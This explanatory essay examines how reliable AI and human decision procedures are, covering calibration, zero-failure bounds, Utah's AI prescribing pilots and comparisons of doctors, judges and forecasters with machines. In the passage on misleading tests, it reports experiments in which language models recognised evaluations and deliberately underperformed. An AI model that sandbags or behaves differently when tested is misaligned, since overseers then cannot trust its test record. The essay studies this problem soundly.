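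GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is coherent enough for many purposes. All seven models did very well when a problem stated every number and needed only a short calculation. They had more trouble when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims. The estimates of the persistent gap come from only 83 cases, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

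Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer and came third, while the two best models used 400 to 500. When rewording a question led a model to reason longer, its gap didn't shrink. This is compatible with the finding of Tak and colleagues, who compared models that reason before answering with models that don't.

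Potash knew the correct probabilities, so he could also check how coherence relates to truth. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's direct answers were much further from the truth. Even when Claude Opus 5.5's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly, they missed the true probability by 0.24 on average, or about 6 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of that error comes from vague words in the problems, such as "usually", which don't stand for exact numbers.

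Incoherence is still a useful warning. If a model's direct answer differs from the figure its other answers imply, at least one of the two must be wrong. In every model, answers with larger gaps between the two tended to be less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But you can't tell from the gap which of the two to believe. When Gemini's answers clearly conflicted, the implied figure was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time, compared with only 28 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash could find this out only by comparing the answers with the correct ones.

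## How can a decision procedure be shown to be reliable?

Unlike Potash, people who rely on a doctor, a formula or an AI system rarely know the right answer when they need it, so they go by how often that source has been right before. But the claim that a source is usually right applies to a class of cases, and nobody can test it until someone specifies the class.

### One belief, many success rates

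Philosophers call Goldman's theory, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, process reliabilism. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, test it on a woman called Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that there is a maple near the house is plainly justified, so a reliable process ought to have produced it. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and something that happens once has no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and Smith's belief belongs to any number of types:

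- forming a belief by looking, which is fairly reliable;
- recognising a maple by the look of its leaves, which is much more reliable; and
- naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable. (The obstruction in Smith's case is a pane of glass.)

Conee and Feldman say that reliabilists need a general rule for picking which type of belief-forming process counts. Picking the type case by case to get the verdict they want would be like saying that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, then looking at the winners to decide which type was suitable. Everyday categories don't supply the rule, because a hasty glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Scientific categories don't supply it either, because one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process.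 Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

In 2004 James Beebe proposed, roughly, that we keep narrowing the type of process until narrowing it further makes no difference to the success rate. Dutant and Olsson replied in 2013 that if we may narrow the type in any way we like, we end up with types that produce only true beliefs or only false ones, and "reliable" then just means "true". Kamans accepts that they refuted Beebe's solution, but has built another one on it.

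Michael Bishop argues that the generality problem faces everyone who defends a belief by citing the reliability of their method, not just reliabilists, because they have to say why that success rate is the relevant one. Conee disagrees in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013), but Bishop's description fits anyone who trusts a doctor or an app because of its record. A hospital has an easier task than a philosopher because it needs a class of past cases that resemble the ones it is about to decide, rather than a rule for every belief anyone could have.

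### Choosing a test set

AI developers choose such a class when they pick a test set, the cases on which they measure a system. Suppose an app for judging skin conditions gets 960 of 1,000 test photographs right. Its makers can truthfully report a success rate of 96 per cent. But the app got 882 of the 900 mild cases right and 78 of the 100 moderate ones. At a clinic where half the patients have mild cases and half have moderate ones, it would be right 88 per cent of the time, and a patient who knows her case is moderate should expect it to be right 78 per cent of the time.

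Testers sometimes find it hard to predict which differences between problems will affect reliability. The decision model Jev always got an edited version of a Linda-type problem wrong, but a tester who had given it only the original would have reported perfect reliability on problems of that type.

Makers who choose the class after seeing the results are in the same position as the racing expert, so it helps if someone else sets the class beforehand. Utah did this in January 2026, when it let an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, clinicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could approve renewals in that class by itself. Good results with blood-pressure tablets therefore did not count towards the reviews required for statins. Each drug class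 still mixed young and old patients. In a narrower class, past patients would resemble the next patient more closely, but there would be fewer of them to learn from.

Ordinary users are less careful to judge an AI separately on each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures with a simulated AI assistant, whose accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as probability theory requires. These estimates were the main influence on whether people accepted the assistant's answers.

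Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to judge an AI afresh on each task. That standard is probably too strict, because AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Still, good grammar in an assistant's answer is weak evidence that the train connections it lists exist.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A percentage of right answers leaves out how sure the reasoner was. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the reasoner is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time.

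The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for such forecasts in 1950. For events that either happen or don't, its usual form is

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Ruth and Sam forecast rain for the same five days:

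| Day | Weather | Ruth's forecast | Squared error | Sam's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | rain | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | rain | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Wednesday | dry | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Thursday | rain | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Friday | dry | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, since she said 60 per cent on five days and it rained on three of them. Sam is overconfident, because it rained on only 75 per cent of the days when he said 90 per cent. But Sam is more accurate if we count any forecast above 50 per cent as a prediction of rain, since he was right on four days and Ruth on three.

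He also has the better Brier score, because the score depends on more than calibration. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts:

B = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both forecasters. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Ruth, who gives the same forecast every day, has a resolution and a calibration error of 0, so she scores 0.24. Sam has a resolution of 0.09 and a calibration error of 0.02, so he scores 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.17.

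Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she says 100 per cent.

Sam's forecasts are more useful to anyone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella, but calibration matters more to people who use the probability itself. Suppose a ticket costs 80 pence and pays £1 if it rains. A gambler who trusts Sam's figures buys four tickets for £3.20 and gets back £3, losing 20 pence. If he trusts Ruth's, he buys none. The same problem arises when a hospital tells an AI system to hand over to staff every case in which it is less than 85 per cent sure. A system as overconfident as Sam would never hand over a case, so staff would have no chance to correct a mistake like Sam's on Wednesday.

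Sam's fault is easier to correct, though. If we read his 90 per cent as 75, his score improves to 0.15, but Ruth's forecasts are identical, so no relabelling can separate one day from another. Five days are far too few to work out Sam's correction, and it would hold only for similar weather. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) report in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong, and that reducing this overconfidence usually requires a purpose-built technical fix.

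### What a run without failures shows

Many procedures go into general use after a trial in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a procedure fails in a proportion p of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

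(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3 per cent after 100 cases and 0.6 per cent after 500. Statisticians call this a 95 per cent bound because a procedure with a higher failure rate would get through that many cases without a failure less than one time in 20. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good the procedure seemed before the trial.

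A short test without failures is weak evidence that a procedure is reliable. A procedure that fails once in 100 cases on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half, from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases.

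### The Utah acne trial

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year trial in Utah in which its AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The system scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), supervision then loosens in stages:

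1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends out prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month.

If none of the first 100 prescriptions were bad, the upper bound on the rate of bad prescriptions would be about 3 per cent when the AI starts to prescribe alone. If none of the 500 were bad, the upper bound would be about 0.6 per cent when full review ends. At that rate, 10,000 later patients would receive about 60 bad prescriptions.

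Utah allows some disagreement between the AI and the physicians who review its prescriptions. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives two conditions for moving to the next stage. The AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95 per cent of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops", cases where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a physician has to take over. Five disagreements in 100 patients would meet the first condition, but the upper bound on the long-run rate of disagreement would be about 10 per cent.

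The second condition does require a clean record, but only patients whom the AI ought to stop provide evidence about it. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* gives pregnancy and a weakened immune system as examples of what rules patients out. If the first 100 patients included ten like this and the AI caught them all, the bound on the proportion it misses would be 26 per cent. If it caught all 50 among the first 500, the bound would still be nearly 6 per cent. (These figures use the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for runs as short as ten.) A clean record over 500 patients would therefore give a bound of 0.6 per cent for patients in general, but about ten times that for the patients in most danger.

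The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors over 96 per cent of the time in internal tests. A test of that size would make the rate very precise. But the company ran the tests itself, and the rate applies to Utah's patients only if the test cases resembled them.

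Agreement with physicians also doesn't prove that the AI is right, because physicians can be wrong too. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months of the Doctronic trial, reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, based on the information it had gathered. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a family doctor's files may contain and pharmacy records often lack, such as recent laboratory results, blood-pressure readings and diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention. A reviewer who lacks the same information as the AI can easily agree with its mistake. In the other 9 per cent of cases, reviewers did notice gaps and asked for more information, such as laboratory results.

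The monthly checks in Nolla's last stage will catch problems slowly. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions in a month and two are bad. A physician who checks 20 at random has about a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad one. Over six such months, the chance rises to about 72 per cent. Patients can also message a physician at any time, and the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

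### When past cases are a poor guide

All of these bounds depend on future cases coming from the same mix as past ones. Fadul hopes the app will one day treat patients as young as 13, and results from 500 adults would be poor evidence about younger patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal, although the parties can amend the proposal in writing. Even without an amendment, the first people to sign up for a new app may differ from those who join once it is familiar.

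A software update also changes the procedure, so strictly speaking the updated model has no record. Few companies would repeat a trial after every update, and a small change may not require it. But Michelle Mello, a health-policy researcher at Stanford, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic trial that once people have accepted a system, its makers may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

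The bounds also assume that errors are independent, which isn't true of errors made by copies of one AI model. Suppose a regulator issues a new warning about a cream, and 1,000 doctors with one patient each have a separate 1 per cent chance of overlooking it. About ten patients will get the wrong prescription. If copies of a single model treat the same patients instead, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model fails to take account of the warning, then there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 patients get the wrong prescription. Otherwise, none of them do.

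The average is ten patients either way, but a record without mistakes is much weaker evidence of reliability for the model. If 1,000 doctors made no mistakes, we could conclude that doctors seldom overlook warnings, whereas 1,000 copies making none would only show that one model handled one warning correctly. Therefore n should count independent cases. If 500 test photographs came from 50 people, and the model always got one person's photographs all right or all wrong, n would be 50 and the bound would be 6 per cent.

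Using a second copy to check the first has the same weakness. If two reviewers each overlook 5 per cent of errors independently, they will both miss only one error in 400, but two copies that tend to overlook the same errors could both miss the full 5 per cent.

A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently during the test. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut the exhaust fumes until the test ended. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately did worse on tests of their abilities. Adding more test cases doesn't help, because 30,000 clean results would show only how the system behaves when it recognises a test. Testers can make their cases harder to tell from real work, or check real work at random afterwards.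 Utah's reviewers have an advantage because they check prescriptions for real patients.

### The cost of mistakes

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools that practise medicine alone must meet very high standards, and he doubts they can. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argued that creams and gels carry little risk, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Wenus has a point about acne, because how reliable a procedure needs to be depends on how much harm its failures would do.

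A less accurate procedure can be the better choice. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 requests to renew a prescription. Each can err by sending a patient to a doctor needlessly or by renewing a drug that the patient should no longer take.

| | Needless referrals | Wrong renewals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 140 | 10 | 85% |
| Bold system | 20 | 30 | 95% |

The cautious system makes 120 more needless referrals and 20 fewer wrong renewals. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong renewal does more than six times as much harm as a needless referral, which seems likely for most heart drugs. Doctronic's system also errs towards caution. It referred 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who judged 31 per cent of these referrals, or nearly 9 per cent of all cases, overcautious. Each overcautious referral only took some of a physician's time and made the patient wait.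 Utah's officials called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

It also matters whether anyone notices a mistake. If an acne cream doesn't work, the patient can see that in the mirror, and Nolla asks about progress every week. Mistakes in renewals are harder to notice. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing their medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or less suitable treatment for months or years. Nobody might ever record this as a failure. If people discover only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). If they discover one failure in five, 500 cases without a known failure give a bound of 3/(0.2 × 500), or 3 per cent, the same as for 100 fully checked cases.

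Tomašev and colleagues say people should also consider whether they can undo a task and how easily they can check the result. A bad email draft does no harm until somebody sends it, but a deleted database may be gone for good. Checking can make even a very unreliable procedure useful. Suppose an AI system has an independent one-in-ten chance of success each time it tries to prove a certain kind of theorem, and a computer can check every proof. After 20 attempts, the chance of having a correct proof is about 88 per cent, and the failed attempts waste only computing time. A system that gave correct medical advice one time in ten would be useless, because patients have no such way to pick out the good advice.

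## When do machines decide better than people, and does combining them help?

A method that errs in 5 per cent of cases may or may not be good enough, depending on the alternative. Patients gain if it replaces doctors who err in 10 per cent of cases, but lose if the doctors err in 2 per cent. Researchers have compared people with formulas and machines in this way since the mid-twentieth century. Some checked decisions against real outcomes, such as whether a woman developed cancer or a defendant came to court. Others ran tests in which experts marked answers that nobody acted on, and success in these tests may not carry over to ordinary work.

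### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of making predictions from the same information. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgment, while the statistical or "mechanical" method applies a fixed rule to them. A parole board, for example, can read a prisoner's file and discuss it, or it can add up points for his age and past offences. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

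The pattern held as researchers did more studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl counted 136 comparisons and reported that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the informal one. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47 per cent, depending on the analysis).

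These formulas were often very simple. Their main advantage was consistency. A formula produces the same result from the same file every time, while a board member may give a prisoner's age a lot of weight one day and hardly any the next. People still had to choose what to measure, and some of the inputs were human judgments, such as an interviewer's rating.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A professor goes to the cinema nearly every week, so a formula predicts that he will go this week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg can make a better prediction. However, people tend to see exceptions like this where there are none, and overrule the formula when they should have left it alone.

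### Bail and the missing outcomes

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict who would miss a court date if released. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date.

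Showing that the program would have done better overall is harder. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The program would also release 80, but it would jail ten people the judge released and release ten he jailed. We know whether the first ten came to court, but not whether the second ten would have, because they were in jail. This is called the selective labels problem. We could guess from released people with similar records, but the judge may have jailed these ten for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a remark about leaving the country.

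Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that courts assign cases to them more or less by chance. With invented numbers, the comparison works like this:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 90 miss court.
2. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of the 80 miss court.
3. The program picks out the 10 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. Six of them turn out to have missed court.
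4. If the court had jailed those 10 as well, 80 people would have been free and 6 would have missed court, compared with the strict judge's 10.

Both procedures jail 20 people, and every outcome in the comparison is known. The real program beat the judges in a comparison of this kind. Wider simulations, which rely on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, suggested that it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed court dates. The defendants and their behaviour were real, but no court had let the program decide.

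A randomised trial can also avoid the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a method that Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published the same year. They used a trial in which a judge saw a risk score only in randomly chosen cases. The cases with and without scores should contain about the same proportion of people who would offend if released. If fewer released people offend in one group, the judge must have detained more of the people who would have offended. They found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone, or a language model, would have made them worse.

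The two results are compatible because the tools and courts were different. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2024) also warns against trusting a formula just because it is a formula. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have consulted about more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

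### Medical screening and diagnosis

Some of the best evidence in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one with AI support. In the AI-supported group, an AI system sorted the X-rays into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

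The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at one screening and found before the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. But the researchers had aimed to rule out a 20 per cent increase, and they did. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and 1.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups had false alarms. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Nobody measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have harmed the patient.

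MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, while *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports how a Google system performed alone on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI picked out 54.1 per cent of the women who had cancer or developed it in that time, and the first radiologist to read the images picked out 43.7 per cent. The AI gave false alarms to 5.7 per cent of the other women, and the radiologist to 4.8 per cent. For every 1,000 women, the AI would have found about two more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms. These readings were compared with the women's actual diagnoses, but the AI's readings did not affect anyone's treatment. When the researchers tried the system at 12 working sites, the mix of cases had changed and they had to reset its threshold.

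AI has also helped doctors in colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when an AI system also analysed the video and in 40.4 per cent when it did not. The trial was too short to show whether fewer patients got cancer.

Most studies of language models in medicine are tests. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 past patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two of the cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Heart specialists who didn't know which assessment was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of those made with AMIE and 24.3 per cent of those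 made without it. They preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment for 46.7 per cent of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7 per cent.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a harder test from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm they would do. Following the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test. In a randomised study on the same cases, 101 American doctors wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources. Several AI systems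 working alone scored higher than the doctors with AI.

### Forecasting

Forecasters are easier to score than doctors because the event either happens or it doesn't. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI systems estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. In its earlier article *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better.

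The gap had closed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. On questions about data series, such as share prices, 17 AI entries ranked above it in preliminary results.

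Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would do on later questions. The forecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters usually discuss questions in teams, which do better. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

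Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about prices is serious. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with someone who simply repeats the market price. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than this copier, and none had reliably done better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so neither the best machine nor the best people had reliably beaten the market.

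On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating human forecasters in a live competition with hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions look only about four months ahead. Even so, we can no longer safely assume that a top human forecaster will beat a top AI on such questions. Less is known about conditional questions, such as how a change in the law would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year ago, and that experts still expected superforecasters to be ahead.

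Machines have also beaten people at commercial forecasting. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the fundraising was still going on. Each ranking's score was its rank correlation with the final results, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for guessing. The human evaluators, who included 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs, scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, which means it put nearly four out of five pairs of projects in the right order. Neither averaging many people's rankings nor combining people with AI beat that score.

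### Legal judgment

A judge's decision is harder to check than a weather forecast. According to *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, one program predicts with 79 per cent accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. That figure measures agreement with the court, so a program that corrected the judges' mistakes would score lower. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions of reoffending to make normative judgments about bail and sentencing. A court that is given a 30 per cent risk of reoffending still has to decide whether that is enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

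In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome the precedents supported. GPT-4o followed the precedents whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. Someone who wants judges to apply the rules will think GPT-4o did better, but someone who wants them to show mercy may prefer the judges, and no later event will show who is right.

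### Driving

Crashes, by contrast, are easy to count. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, compared its cars' crash record over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 96 per cent fewer collisions with other vehicles at junctions that caused injuries. These figures measure real outcomes on public roads, but the company did the analysis, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85 per cent figure is imprecise. The human benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or speeding, so the gap between the cars and a careful driver would be smaller.

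The comparison covered ordinary streets. Waymo later began offering freeway rides, and its cars have since had failures there. A good record at city junctions is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and the hazards are different.

### Choosing research experiments

Machines can now also do well at deciding what to investigate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The contestant proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent programmed and ran it, and the contestant studied the result and proposed another. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem without AI help, and the best attempt became the standard.

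Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and the true figure could plausibly be between 1.15 and 4.37. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. They measured how much results varied randomly and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The experts had known the rule, so the comparison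 is unfair to the model, and with only four problems the fall could be due to chance. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that wins on a well-defined problem will also win on a vague one.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

A hospital can use both a doctor and a machine, but whether they decide better together than either would alone depends on how they settle their disagreements. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each check the same 100 X-rays for fractures.

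| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 60 | 10 |
| Radiologist wrong | 20 | 10 |

The radiologist is right 70 times and the AI 80 times. They disagree on 30 X-rays, and since the only answers are yes and no, one of them must be right each time. If the radiologist has the final say and settles a proportion q of the disagreements correctly, the pair gets

60 + 30 × q

Suppose a radiologist and an AI read the same X-rays, and she makes the final decision when they disagree. Both are right on 60 of the X-rays. They disagree on another 30, of which the AI gets 20 right and she gets 10. If she always knew whom to believe, the pair would get 90 right. If she tossed a coin, they would get 75 on average, which is worse than the 80 the AI gets alone. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than two-thirds of the disagreements correctly, so she must have some way of telling which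 cases it gets wrong.

This gets harder as machines improve. If the AI were right in 29 of the 30 disagreements, she would have to settle all 30 correctly to beat it. Choosing between their answers can't correct the 10 X-rays that both get wrong, so a partner who makes different mistakes is more useful than one who makes the same ones.

If the hospital can divide the work in advance, nobody has to spot the machine's errors one by one. For example, if it knows that the AI is poor at reading children's X-rays, it can send those to the radiologist. She can also help when she has information that the machine lacks, as with the professor's broken leg.

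### How real pairs perform

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images. The experiments predate today's AI systems, but from the radiologist's sums we would expect much the same pattern, because someone who is worse at a task usually finds it hard to judge when a better performer has made a mistake.

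Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. The first row of the table below covers a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, which Sánchez describes. The second covers a trial with 70 clinicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, in which an AI system compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. The third covers *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with the answer and citations of an AI system called CORA.

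| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

(The three tests used different questions and marking, so the rows can't be compared with each other. The last figure follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues give.)

In the second trial, the gap between clinicians with AI and AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first in 219 of the 736 answers. CORA was right in 171 of these (78 per cent), while the doctors' final answers were correct in 141 (64 per cent). The doctors would have done better to copy CORA every time, although choosing perfectly between their own answer and CORA's would have made them right in 94 per cent of all 736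 answers.

Wu and colleagues found that the doctors in their study often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. When doctors used the AI, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's. So the doctors knew useful things that the AI had missed, but the pairs left much of what each side knew unused.

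People who know little about a subject can gain a lot from working with a machine. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Students with a language model gave the right disease as their first choice 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without.

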